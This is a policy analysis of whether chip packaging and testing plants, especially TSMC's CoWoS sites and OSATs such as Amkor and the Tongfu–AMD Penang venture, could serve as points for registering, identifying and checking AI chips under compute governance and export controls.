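# Chip packaging and testing facilities as enforcement points for compute governance

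## How an AI chip is packaged and tested, and what a regulator might do there

A data-centre AI chip is a processor for training and running large AI models. It is made in two stages. A front-end fabricator, or fab, forms the circuits on a round silicon wafer. A back-end plant then tests the circuits, cuts the wafer into pieces called dies, joins the dies to memory, seals them in a package and tests the result. Some fabs run their own back-end plants. Others leave packaging and testing to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT). The chip designer AMD (2025) points out that after a wafer is etched, someone must still mount the silicon, connect it and check it for errors to produce a working processor. The back end is therefore a possible enforcement point, a place in the supply chain where somebody can apply or check a rule on every chip that passes.

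These rules are part of compute governance, which steers AI development by monitoring or controlling the chips and data centres it needs ("compute" means computing power). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for targeting compute rather than data, algorithms or finished models: outsiders can detect the buildings and electricity that large training runs need, governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and the number of operations in a training run can be counted and roughly indicates what the model can do. Laws already use these properties. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers who train general-purpose models with more than 10^25 operations, and US export controls restrict chips above certain performance levels.

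Ansari complains that nobody can independently verify much of this. Developers report their own training figures, and the export controls themselves give officials no way to confirm who is using a chip after its sale or to detect that it has gone through a third country. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms that might make verification possible, from cloud billing records, which exist now, to tamper-resistant counters inside the chip, which need years of research. Many of them apply to chips already running in a data centre, whereas a measure at a packaging or testing plant would apply before the chip reaches a customer.

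### From wafer to server

Nvidia's Blackwell graphics processor (GPU) is a good example because outsiders have documented how it is built. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes one taken from a server. It has two GPU dies, each close to the largest size that chipmaking equipment can print, packaged with eight stacks of memory. Its successor, Rubin, has the same general form. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that Rubin systems had begun shipping in volume and that they use the same family of packaging. Park Ji-eun (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24 reports that each Rubin GPU also has eight memory stacks. The tests below follow the general flow for chips of this type that Hurtarte (2025) gave in *Test Insertions and Test Challenges for AI-HPC in CoW[P]oS*, a keynote for the test-machine maker Teradyne. Nvidia's own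 flow may differ in detail.

The wafer comes from a fab, which for some Blackwell chips is now near Phoenix, Arizona. In wafer test, fine needles touch the contact pads of each die, and a machine sends in electrical patterns and compares the response with that of a working die. Traditionally, this step checks for broken transistors and connections but does not test the operation of the chip as a whole. That is changing, because a bad die costs more to discard later in production. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerator Testing Depends On DFT Innovations* describes a move to run as many functional tests as possible at this first step, to check how the parts behave in operation.

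The same kind of machine can write to the die's eFuses, tiny memory cells that a burst of current changes permanently. Hurtarte lists eFuse work among the jobs of automatic test equipment, along with trimming, the fine adjustment of a circuit's electrical settings. Plants use that equipment on both wafers and finished packages, so a manufacturer can write some fuses before packaging and others after. Fuses can hold an identity number for the die (an electronic chip identifier, or ECID), secret keys, or settings that switch off parts of the chip. This is probably the most useful step in the sequence for a regulator, because a plant can give each chip a unique, permanent identifier or key with an electrical signal, provided the designer has left fuses for the purpose.

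A saw then cuts the wafer into separate dies. Blackwell wafers are cut in Taiwan, even those made in Arizona. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* reports that TSMC, which owns the Arizona fab, has all its capacity for this type of packaging in Taiwan, and that the American wafers travel roughly 7,000 miles before they are diced. Sawing can damage a die, and Hurtarte marks a test of the separated dies as a new step in the process.

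The next step is advanced packaging, which joins several dies, usually processors and memory, so closely that they work as one chip. TSMC's method is called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). The plant sets the GPU dies and the memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring, and bonds them to it with microscopic solder bumps. The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of typically up to 12 memory dies on a base die that checks them. HBM can account for more than half the cost of the package, an Advantest manager says in Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerators Usher In New Era For IC Test*. That gives its buyers a commercial reason to keep count of every stack. Memory companies build and test the stacks, and Nvidia buys from three of them, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026).

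The joining step also helps determine the chip's legal status, because US export controls on sales to China cover memory bandwidth as well as processing performance. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. Memory bandwidth depends largely on the kind and number of HBM stacks, and nobody can measure it on the real part until the stacks are in place. The first chance to do so is a test of the half-built module, another of Hurtarte's new additions. This test is difficult because the only electrical access is through the larger bumps on the underside, and Teradyne (2026) reports that today's wafer-probing machines cannot handle modules of this size.

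The plant then attaches the module to a package substrate, a small layered board that spreads the fine wiring out to contacts large enough for an ordinary circuit board. A metal lid may go on top to carry heat away, and a laser may engrave an identifier on the outside. Wevolver's *OSAT Semiconductor Services* (2025) describes both steps for packaged chips in general. The dies are now out of sight, and the engraving doesn't prove what they are, so an inspector would need an electrical reading or an X-ray to find out.

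In final test, the plant puts the finished package back on a test machine. *Burn-In at an Inflection Point* (Israni, 2026) lists the purposes of this step as performance, yield and binning, which means sorting parts into grades. During burn-in, which comes next, the plant runs the chip at raised heat and voltage so that weak units fail before they reach a data centre. System-level test then places the chip in something close to a real computer running real software. Many functions can be tested only at this stage. IBM's engineers, for example, run their most demanding AI models on the company's accelerator with the chip already on its card, at voltages and temperatures chosen to provoke errors. Some companies only test chips. TVBS News reports that one of them, KYEC, offers wafer test, final test, burn-in and system-level test for AI processors, and in May 2026 the company opened a plant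 in Singapore that does all four (KYEC, 2026).

Time on these machines is scarce. An IBM engineer told Semiconductor Engineering that manufacturers can run only a small subset of the tests available to them, and a regulator's check would compete for the same time. A short check might require few extra machines, though. Park reports shipments of more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, and 1,000 racks of 72 GPUs hold 72,000 GPUs. Testing each GPU for one more minute would take 1,200 machine-hours a month, or less than two machines running day and night, not counting the time to load and unload the GPUs. Testing each for another hour would take about a hundred machines.

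Last, a contract manufacturer such as Foxconn or Wistron mounts the packages on boards and builds the boards into trays and racks. Nvidia relies on outside suppliers for every phase, from wafer to finished product. It controls the design, and a designer in that position normally decides what to test for and what to program into the fuses.

The table lists the same steps from a regulator's point of view. The two middle columns are partly inferred from what the equipment does, because test engineers write about defects rather than regulation.

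| Step | What the plant can observe | What it can change | Who usually does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | Which dies work, and where each sits on the wafer | Which dies go forward | Fab, OSAT or test-only company |
| Fuse programming | The number, key or setting that goes into each die | Identity, keys and enabled features, permanently | Whoever runs the test machine, to the designer's instructions |
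| Cutting into dies | How many good dies leave each wafer | Which dies go forward | Fab's own packaging plant or OSAT |
| Joining on the interposer | Number and type of processor dies and HBM stacks | Memory capacity and bandwidth; in principle, an added security die | Fab's own packaging plant or OSAT, with stacks from memory makers |
| Mounting on the substrate | The package's internal structure, by X-ray | Lid, outer markings, any seal | Fab's own packaging plant or OSAT |
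| Final test and burn-in | Electrical performance of the complete package | Grade, and any fuses still unwritten | OSAT or test-only company |
| System-level test | Speed on real AI workloads | Grade; software that the chip loads at start-up | OSAT, test-only company or designer |
| Board and server assembly | Which chip goes into which server, and often where the server goes | Board-level security parts, enclosures | Contract manufacturer |

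The divisions in the last column are less clear in practice. TSMC is a fab that also packages chips, and it now includes packaging and testing in its definition of the foundry business. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC has also signed a ten-year agreement to buy packaging and test services from Amkor, an OSAT. The head of proteanTecs, a chip-monitoring firm, told Semiconductor Engineering that each die in a package can come from a different supplier, with yet another business doing the packaging, and that this makes it unclear who is to blame when something fails. A regulator who found an unregistered chip would likewise have to work out which company was responsible.

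Another limit applies to most of the table. Operators of packaging and testing plants handle the chips and know which company ordered the work, but they do not ordinarily know who will eventually buy the chips, let alone what the buyer will compute with them.

### Four measures and five tests

The measures that a government might place in these plants fall into four groups. Registration means that the plant records each chip's identity as it passes and sends the record to a chip registry, a list of which AI chips exist and who holds them. Provisioning means installing keys, identities or settings during manufacture. A plant might write keys into fuses or add a small security module, so that the chip can later prove what it is to a distant checker. (The protected circuit and keys that such functions depend on are the chip's root of trust.)

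Tamper evidence means building the package or its enclosure so that interference leaves a visible or measurable trace. A tamper-responding design also reacts to interference, for example by erasing its keys. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for AI hardware, as in nuclear inspections, because absolute tamper-proofing is unrealistic. Performance checks measure a chip against a legal limit before it leaves the country or changes hands.

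The comparison in later sections uses five tests to judge whether a back-end plant suits any of these measures. The same tests apply equally to a fab, a cloud provider or a customs post. They have no official standing, and someone else might reasonably choose a different set.

1. Few sites do the work. Inspectors can visit a dozen plants regularly. They cannot visit a thousand.
2. Every relevant chip passes through. Chips that take another route never enter the registry, and those are likely to be the ones a regulator most wants to find.
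3. The site can measure or alter what matters. A wafer-test machine cannot measure the memory bandwidth of a chip that has no memory yet.
4. An outsider can check the site's work. A plant's own log proves little unless someone else can compare it with the chips.
5. Going around the site is costly. Amkor's packaging campus in Arizona gives some idea of what a substitute takes: Tom's Hardware describes a $7 billion project that broke ground in October 2025 and should begin production in early 2028.

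These five tests can conflict. At each later step, a plant can examine more of the finished chip, but by then the chip may have changed hands several times, and more companies may share the work. Measures also differ in how much they depend on each of the five. A registry depends most on coverage, because if the list has large gaps, a chip's absence from it is not suspicious. A performance check can be useful even at a single laboratory, as long as the law requires the right chips to be sent there and the laboratory has no stake in the result.

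### Three kinds of evidence

Industry surveys count plants, owners and capacity, which helps show whether there are only a few sites and whether chips could bypass them. Surveys also go out of date quickly. Tom's Hardware expects the first AI chips with American wafers, packaging and memory around 2028 to 2029, so a survey from 2026 would show none. Even an accurate survey cannot show that a regulatory measure would work inside a plant.

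Designs and laboratory experiments can show that a chip can hold a key securely or that an enclosure registers an intrusion. They seldom show how these mechanisms perform on a production line that handles 72,000 chips a month, where a false alarm scraps a part worth thousands of dollars. Ansari's ratings separate mechanisms that have a functional prototype or a production system from those that exist only as proposals. According to Ansari, on-chip metering of computation has no working prototype, though many policy papers take it for granted. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough to matter.

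The rules now in force come from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls and has begun to give packaging and testing companies a role in them. Such rules show what a government thought practicable, who must comply and what a company must sign or submit, but not how many chips were exported in violation of them. Some rules have also had little to apply to. In February 2026, for example, the US government granted Nvidia a licence to ship small amounts of its H200 chip to specific customers in China, on condition that the chips were first inspected in the United States. When Nvidia filed its annual report that month, it had earned no revenue under the licence and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

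## Industry evidence: where packaging and testing happen and who owns the plants

As of late 2026, TSMC does most of the world's advanced packaging of AI chips, and all its plants for that work are in Taiwan. Many more companies, in many more countries, do ordinary packaging and testing. Whether the work is concentrated at a few sites therefore depends on which step a regulator chooses. It also depends on whose chips the regulator cares about, because China has its own packaging industry.

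### Ordinary packaging and testing

Ordinary packaging means mounting a die on a substrate, connecting it and sealing it, without the interposer and stacked memory of a data-centre GPU. The largest OSAT, ASE, has plants in Taiwan, China, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore, according to AMD, one of its customers. Amkor is the largest OSAT with headquarters in the United States, and JCET and Tongfu are Chinese. *A Global View Versus a U.S. Focus on Outsourced Assembly and Test* (Arjunamahanthi, Kottur and colleagues) describes Southeast Asia as an emerging hub for low-cost packaging, and Deloitte expects American and European investment in new plants in India, Vietnam and Malaysia. A registration rule covering all ordinary packaging would apply to a long and growing list of plants, so it would fail the "few sites" test.

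This matters more because some chips useful for AI do not need advanced packaging. The trade publication I-Connect007 gives the example of Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which does not use TSMC's CoWoS process. A measure applied only in CoWoS plants would not cover that chip.

Many companies test chips, too. OSATs commonly test what they package, and Amkor is building wafer and final testing into its new Arizona campus. TSMC and specialists such as KYEC also test chips.

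It is hard to tell from published figures how concentrated AI chip testing is. Capacity estimates usually count the wafers that packaging lines can process, and TSMC's market statistics combine packaging, testing, mask-making and other work in a single category, "Foundry 2.0". These figures would look the same whether a specialist like KYEC tested half of the world's AI chips or a tenth.

Testing is probably also easier to move than advanced packaging, because companies such as Teradyne sell test machines to many plants, whereas CoWoS is TSMC's own process. If so, checks at final test would need more inspectors and be easier to avoid than checks at the interposer step, even though a plant can measure the complete chip at final test.

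### Who can package an AI chip

Far fewer companies can do advanced packaging, and the number shrinks as the packages grow. Equipment suppliers at a Taipei trade show told the news site Domino Theory that this is because newer packages hold more processors and memory and need more layers of fine wiring (*Advanced Packaging Is the Latest AI Bottleneck*).

TSMC provides 90% of the industry's advanced packaging, according to Domino Theory's *Taiwanese Packaging Ecosystem Adjusts to AI Boom*. *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026), from the Taiwanese news agency CNA, summarises a New York Times report that TSMC does almost all of it. Neither estimate comes with a definition of "advanced packaging", so they show only rough agreement that TSMC is far ahead.

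TSMC's annual report for 2025 gives the addresses of advanced back-end plants in Tainan (two), Taoyuan, Taichung, Miaoli and Chiayi. Zhao (赵), in *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, adds Hsinchu. That is fewer than a dozen sites on one island, few enough for inspectors to visit regularly. Some may have little to do with AI. Zhao reports that equipment suppliers expect the first Chiayi plants to begin with a type of packaging made for Apple and start CoWoS later.

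The OSATs' share is less certain. TrendForce (2026) cites an estimate that TSMC's CoWoS capacity could reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that OSAT partners could add another 50,000 to 60,000. That would give the OSATs between a quarter and a third of the total, which does not fit well with a TSMC share of 90%.

Part of the gap may be due to timing, since the estimate includes new OSAT lines. Some wafers could also be counted in two companies' capacity, because TSMC outsources parts of the process to ASE and Amkor, according to Webull's account of an April 2026 CNBC report. If TSMC still joins the processor to its memory in nearly every case, a regulator could cover nearly every chip with a measure at that step in TSMC's plants. But the measure could miss up to a third of capacity if OSATs do the whole job on some wafers. ASE forecasts that its advanced-packaging sales will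 double in 2026, according to AllMind's *AI's next bottleneck*, a summary of the same CNBC report.

Intel and Samsung also have their own advanced packaging. Intel stacks dies at a plant in New Mexico, and Tom's Hardware calls Intel the only company doing advanced packaging at scale in the United States. Intel built the operation for its own products but has begun to attract outside customers. It already packages chips for Amazon, according to AllMind's summary, and Tom's Hardware relays a report that Google has booked Intel to package more than 3 million of Google's AI processors in 2028. Samsung can combine its own memory and processors in one package, according to Arjunamahanthi and colleagues. It is therefore both a memory supplier to the AI chip industry and a possible alternative to TSMC, though its share of AI packaging is less well documented than TSMC's.

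### American wafers still go to Taiwan

NVIDIA says that TSMC's Phoenix fab makes Blackwell wafers in volume, and that it and its partners have brought manufacturing back to the US to "build and test" the chips in Arizona. But a wafer fab can test only unpackaged dies. Final testing happens after the dies have been packaged in Taiwan.

Chips made in Arizona were still going to Taiwan for packaging in the second half of 2026. Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, reported on 27 July that TSMC had made some of the first GB300s, a newer Blackwell product, in Arizona and had to send them to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. No plant has opened since to replace that step. *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (Evertiq, 2026), published on 7 December, lists advanced packaging at the site as part of a buildout that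 will take years.

The Arizona fabs are well ahead of the packaging plants meant to serve them. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the first fab was adding to TSMC's profits and that the second would begin receiving equipment in the last quarter of the year. In January, TSMC was still applying for a permit to build a packaging plant, according to Manufacturing Dive. *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion* (Han, 2026) reported in July that Taiwan's government had since approved a $20 billion transfer to the company's American subsidiary for a wafer fab and a packaging plant. TSMC executives have promised packaging capacity in Arizona before 2029.

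Tom's Hardware reports that every HBM stack in production also comes from East Asia, either from SK hynix and Samsung plants in South Korea or from Micron plants in Taiwan and Japan. It also reports that production of the package substrates is concentrated in Japan and Taiwan. A GPU with American dies can therefore still be assembled mostly in East Asia.

TSMC is meanwhile adding plants in Taiwan. In July 2026 Taiwan's science minister announced an expansion at Chiayi. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026) reported three additional plants, while AsiaOne's *TSMC to add 2 advanced chip packaging plants in Chiayi* (2026) reported two. Zhao's article reports both that mass production began at the existing plants in June and that workers are still installing equipment there for steady production in 2027. Both could be true of a plant in its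 first months, but a regulator planning inspections would want to know which lines were running.

Packaging and testing capacity is growing in Malaysia as well. In 2022, a joint venture between Tongfu and AMD announced a new site in Penang costing 2 billion ringgit (about $454 million), according to *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026). Wilcox puts the venture's total floor space in Malaysia, including that site, at more than 2.3 million square feet.

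| Site | Owner | Work | Status in early December 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taoyuan, Taichung, Miaoli and Hsinchu, Taiwan | TSMC | Advanced packaging, including CoWoS | Operating | TSMC, Zhao |
| Chiayi, Taiwan, first phase | TSMC | Apple chips at first, CoWoS later | Starting up | Zhao |
| Chiayi, Taiwan, second phase | TSMC | Advanced packaging | One plant under construction, more announced | Zhao |
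| New Mexico | Intel | Die stacking, mainly for Intel's own chips | Operating | Tom's Hardware |
| Singapore | KYEC | All test stages | Opened in May 2026 | KYEC |
| Penang, Malaysia | Tongfu, with AMD as minority owner | Packaging for AMD and others | Operating; further site announced in 2022 | Wilcox |
| Peoria, Arizona | Amkor | Wafer test, advanced packaging, final test | Under construction; production due in early 2028 | Amkor, Tom's Hardware |
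| Phoenix, Arizona | TSMC | CoWoS and die stacking | Planned; due before 2029 | Tom's Hardware |
| West Lafayette, Indiana | SK hynix | HBM packaging | Initial work began in April 2026; mass production due in the second half of 2028 | Tom's Hardware |

If these plans hold, the number of advanced-packaging sites for AI chips should stay small enough to inspect through 2029, but which governments have authority over them will change. In 2026, an American official who wants to see a GPU and its memory joined has to go to Taiwan, with Taiwan's permission. By 2029, some of that work should be in Arizona, where US law applies directly.

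### How hard it is to use another plant

A chip designer who wanted to avoid TSMC's packaging plants would currently struggle to find a substitute. Domino Theory put the shortfall in CoWoS supply at about 20% in June 2026 and cited an analyst, Bruce Bateman, who believes TSMC has no more capacity to allocate until new plants open. The skill is scarce too. TSMC has worked on CoWoS for more than a decade. It also plans to rely more on SoIC, its method for stacking dies directly on top of each other, which industry sources cited by TrendForce (2025) doubt OSATs can easily copy.

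The planned cost of Amkor's Arizona campus has risen from $7 billion to about $12 billion. In September 2026 the company announced a second phase that would bring the site to about 93,000 square metres of cleanroom, with completion expected by the end of 2029. The first phase alone needs more than two years from ground-breaking to production, even though Amkor is experienced, has government funding and has signed up Apple and Nvidia as customers.

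The shortage is the obstacle least likely to last. TrendForce relays a forecast that the supply gap will narrow to about 10% by the end of 2026 and shrink further in 2027. Forecasters have underestimated the expansion before. In June 2025, DIGITIMES expected TSMC's CoWoS capacity to reach 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and the estimate TrendForce relayed a year later is 36% to 59% higher. Intel's work for outside customers suggests that lack of skill will also become less of an obstacle, at least for companies with Intel's resources.

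Nvidia has little reason to leave its main packager over a registration step that adds a minute to each chip. Smugglers usually want finished chips, which have already been through the plant by the time anyone can steal or resell them. Companies and governments that expect a rule to deny them chips altogether have the strongest motive to avoid these plants, but they would need their own designs, fabs and packaging. Enforcement at packaging plants therefore easily meets the "costly to go around" test for the chips that TSMC packages today. China's government is the only one paying for a complete alternative.

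### AMD, Tongfu and a plant in Malaysia

A plant's location may not determine who controls it, as AMD's sale of its plants to Tongfu shows. In April 2016 AMD sold an 85% stake in its only two packaging plants, in Suzhou in China and Penang in Malaysia, to affiliates of Tongfu for about $371 million and kept the other 15%. According to Wilcox, a Chinese state fund for the chip industry provided roughly three-quarters of the money. The US committee that screens foreign investment for security risks did not review the sale, which was seen as a routine step in AMD's move from manufacturing to design alone.

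AMD also gave the two joint ventures a licence to its packaging technology. AMD's filing with US regulators described the licence briefly and left the agreement out of the exhibits, so Wilcox takes the details from a document that Tongfu submitted to China's securities regulator in December 2016. The licence is free, permanent and irrevocable, and would remain in force if AMD sold its remaining stake. The joint ventures may use the technology only at the Suzhou and Penang plants, but for any customer.

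Wilcox argues that US export controls on packaging, introduced in 2025, came nine years too late to reach this technology. That seems legally right, since the controls cover shipments of chips and Tongfu already has the knowledge. It is less certain how useful that knowledge is for AI chips. AMD licensed the methods it was using in those plants at the time of the sale, which Wilcox describes as foundations for advanced packaging. AMD used TSMC to package its own MI300X AI chip.

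There is less evidence about Huawei than the case's reputation might suggest. In its 2016 filing, Tongfu names HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, as an important customer in a passage about the former AMD plants. Wilcox found no later public filing that documents the use of AMD's licensed technology for anyone except AMD. Tongfu declined to answer when asked on investor websites whether the Penang plant packages Huawei's Ascend AI chips. In May 2025 Malaysia announced a deployment of Ascend chips and withdrew the announcement within a day under US pressure, but the presence of the chips in the country would not show where they were packaged. The evidence leaves open whether the plant does work for Huawei, which an inspector there could probably settle quickly.

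AMD still depends on the plants. It bought $1.5 billion of services from the joint venture in the first nine months of 2025, a quarter more than in the same period of 2024 and about four times what Tongfu paid for its 85% share. Wilcox believes no other supplier could take on this volume for AMD's main processor lines, so a US sanction on Tongfu would immediately hurt an American company. A regulator usually benefits when a plant is hard to bypass, but here that difficulty also helps protect the plant's owner from sanctions.

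Malaysia, the United States and China each have some influence over the Penang plant. Malaysia can send inspectors because the plant is on its territory, though Wilcox notes that the country has no security review for foreign investment. The United States has influence through AMD, the plant's customer and minority owner, and China through Tongfu's shareholders. The US list of approved OSATs excludes any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so the Penang plant cannot qualify despite its location and American customer. A rule based only on location would treat it like any other Malaysian plant. I expect most disputes over back-end measures to involve plants like this one, where rules based on ownership and rules based on location lead to different results.

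### China's own packaging plants

China has large packaging companies and a mature business in ordinary packaging, but its capacity to package AI chips is much harder to establish. Tongfu told investors in March 2026 that it was "actively deploying" chiplet packaging, which joins several smaller dies, and other advanced methods, but the statement included no output figure. Arjunamahanthi and colleagues describe JCET and the Chinese fab company SMIC as developing packaging for cars and connected devices, but their account is brief and JCET may well do more.

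The best available clue suggests that China has a shortage of packaging capacity. Wilcox cites a March 2026 report from the Chinese securities industry that identified packaging, rather than wafer production, as the limit on how many AI chips China can deploy. Securities firms have an interest in making packaging companies look important, so the report is weak evidence about the size of the shortage, but better evidence that people in the Chinese market regard packaging as a serious constraint.

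Foreign export controls add to the difficulty. Deloitte reports that the Netherlands restricts exports of measuring and inspection equipment used in dense chip stacking, and that export controls also cover several kinds of machines needed to test and validate advanced chips. It expects China to explore advanced packaging to get more from chips made with older processes, and the United States to respond with further controls.

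A measure that depends on plants outside China could therefore reach nearly every advanced chip that Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon designs, but not Chinese chips that Chinese fabs make and Chinese plants package. Its coverage would include foreign-designed chips that later enter China, legally or illegally. A registry of chips packaged outside China might thus help trace smuggled GPUs but give a poor estimate of China's total computing power.

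The limit could move in either direction. While packaging capacity in China is scarce, Chinese designers have a reason to look for it abroad, at foreign plants that would then handle some of their chips. But pressure from foreign regulators gives them, and the Chinese state, a reason to build more capacity at home. Wilcox notes that the Chinese government was already calling for tax benefits to be extended to packaging companies in 2011, long before the US government treated packaging as strategic.

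### What market data cannot show

Most of the figures above measure money or capacity, but a regulator needs to know how many chips are made. TSMC, for example, plans to put 10% to 20% of its 2026 capital budget into a group that includes advanced packaging, testing and mask-making, according to an earnings-call transcript on AllMind. Zhao calculates this as $5.6 billion to $11.2 billion. That range doesn't show how much will go to CoWoS lines or how many GPUs those lines will produce.

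The number of packages a CoWoS wafer yields depends on their size, which changes with each generation of chip, so capacity in wafers doesn't translate directly into a number of packages. Capacity is also what a plant could process in a month rather than what it did process. Later articles can easily repeat a year-end forecast as if it were current capacity.

No market survey records which plant handled a particular chip. TSMC might join a GPU to its memory in Tainan, an OSAT might finish the package elsewhere, and a specialist such as KYEC might test it in a third place. The public figures would be the same if one plant had done all three steps. Deloitte predicts that companies will probably have to disclose more of this, including who packaged the chip, where the HBM and processor were joined, and which country receives the product. For now, that information is in the production records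 of the designers and their suppliers, and a regulator would have to get it from them.

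## Engineering evidence: identifying and registering each chip

For complex processors, those production records often cover each individual die. Manufacturers number dies so that engineers can trace a fault to the wafer or machine that caused it. A chip registry could use the same numbers, although they identify pieces of silicon rather than finished products and were not designed to detect smuggling.

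### How a die gets its number

An ECID records where a die came from. It usually contains the lot (a batch of wafers that go through the fab together), the wafer number, the die's x and y position on the wafer, and the test program used, according to a manager at Onto Innovation, an inspection equipment maker, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips For Traceability*. No two dies share the same lot, wafer and position, so each ECID is unique without a central office issuing it.

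Manufacturers normally write the ECID during wafer test, before they cut the wafer. To read it later, an engineer powers up the chip and runs a short program through its pins. A 2013 revision of IEEE 1149.1, a standard for testing chips on circuit boards, defined a common register for the number. IEEE-USA InSight reported at the time that a buyer could compare the number with the markings on the package using tools that cost less than $250. Cankaya points out in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that an inspector can read the number without opening the package, because the standard connection consists of four or five pins that can be reached on the board.

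ECIDs are common in processors but not in every kind of chip. SC Magazine's *Detecting and reducing counterfeit chips* calls them "far from universal" but says they have caught on in complex devices. The chairman of the group behind the 2013 revision of the standard hoped that most digital chips would have one within about five years of the standard starting to be adopted. ASSET InterTech, which sells test tools, later asked why adoption had taken so long. A designer can number its dies in its own format, but an inspector might then need the designer's software to read the numbers.

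An ECID also doesn't prove that a chip is the one registered under that number. The number is hard to change because a burned fuse cannot be restored, but Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure* warns that people may copy or tamper with simple identifiers. To confirm a chip's identity, an inspector needs either a secret key inside the chip or a physical feature that nobody can copy.

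A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that can give each chip its own identifier. The most familiar kind uses SRAM, the ordinary working memory in digital chips. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, depending on tiny accidental differences between its transistors. Most cells settle the same way every time, so a block of 256 or 1,024 bytes gives a pattern specific to that chip. A few cells are so evenly balanced that they vary from one start to the next. Error correction removes this noise, and a compression step turns the corrected pattern into a stable identifier.

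Unlike an ECID, a PUF contains no information about the wafer or lot. A registry can't use a PUF until it has been measured, so a plant would have to power up each chip, take a reading and store it beside the chip's number. Zewe (2026), in *Chip-processing method could assist cryptography schemes to keep data secure*, notes that schemes using PUFs typically keep secret information about the fingerprint on a third party's server, which creates another weakness. Ansari rates chip registries as achievable in the near term but cites a researcher who wants more work on the security and feasibility of PUFs. Chip designers may adopt PUFs anyway. According to Semiconductor Engineering, design teams are switching to them in large part because the memory cells that hold ECIDs are becoming less reliable as transistors shrink.

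### What packaging adds

A finished GPU package holds several dies and memory stacks, so no single die number identifies everything in it. Onto Innovation explains that tracing a part depends on accurate bookkeeping until the part has a physical mark. Before then, the part changes form and often changes owner. The separate histories of the dies and memory stacks come together at the packaging plant.

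An Amkor engineer described to Semiconductor Engineering how packages are tracked through assembly. Each package substrate arrives with a small square code of 14 by 14 or 16 by 16 dots, which gives its lot and its position on the panel it came from. A camera reads the code at every stage of assembly, and the plant stores it with the process and equipment used. In the last packaging step, the plant engraves a second code on the outside of the package and links it to the first. If the plant has also logged which dies and memory stacks went onto that substrate, the outer code can be used to look them up.

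Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain* calls this the "as-built" record, and it may be an inspector's only source for the information. A Teradyne manager gives the example of a package with ten small dies. Each die has a number, but some of the numbers may be unreadable because other dies cover them.

Engineers already use these links in production. A manager at Advantest, which makes test machines, describes powering up a chip at final test, reading its ECID and fetching the test results from its wafer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Plugging Gaps In The IC Supply Chain* reports that manufacturers have built systems over the past two decades to combine data from wafer test, assembly and final test. A plant that packages AI chips therefore probably holds most of the data a registry would need.

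The information moves less easily between companies. The chief technology officer of SEMI, the main association for chip equipment and materials suppliers, told Semiconductor Engineering that nobody has yet developed a global system for tracking a chip from design to the end of its life, and that companies disagree about whether the benefits would justify the risks. Several experts said assembly plants lag behind fabs in traceability.

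SEMI has worked on standards to fill part of the gap. Its *Single Device Traceability Task Force* describes a draft under which each supplier marks its products with unique identifiers and the customer rejects any that are unreadable or don't match the shipping information. If a package with several dies fails, the chip designer gives the package's identifier to the OSAT, which sends back a manufacturing report and the identifiers of the components. The designer then takes the component identifiers to the fabs, which reply directly to the designer because the OSAT may not know what the dies do and the designer may not want it to know. A regulator who asked only the OSAT could therefore receive an accurate list of identifiers without learning which ones belong to AI processors.

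Another SEMI standard, T26, concerns how parts combine into larger products and who is responsible at each step. Each factory could record this by issuing a signed digital certificate that refers to the certificates of the parts it received, from wafer to package to board to server. The designer would specify what the certificates contain. This would suit a designer worried about counterfeits, but a government would still need legal access to the certificates.

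### Who would report, and when

Proposals for an AI chip registry would record an identifier and an owner for each chip, but they differ on when to register it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes tracking that starts at the fab, where an international consortium would monitor production. Companies would then move the wafers and dies through cutting and packaging under a chain of custody, and the most recent holder would be responsible for anything that went missing. The chip's identifier would be added to an owner directory only when the chip reached its final owner. Shavit worried that the plants that handle chips after the fab are less concentrated than the fabs, which is true of ordinary packaging but not of the advanced packaging that most AI chips need.

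*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) proposes that chip producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer to a ledger that auditors could check. It lists assembly and test firms among the companies that could help track chips. According to the paper, it is an open question how to add a physical identifier cheaply without harming the chip. Many processors already have ECIDs, so the unsolved part is probably making an identifier that is hard to copy.

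*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, examined a US registry in which manufacturers would register chips and owners would report transfers to BIS. Registration would need the cooperation of only two or three companies, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. Most other designers rented out access to their chips instead of selling them. Those chips matter more as companies such as Google order their own processors in large numbers. A rule aimed at packaging plants would include these processors, which a rule aimed at chip vendors might miss.

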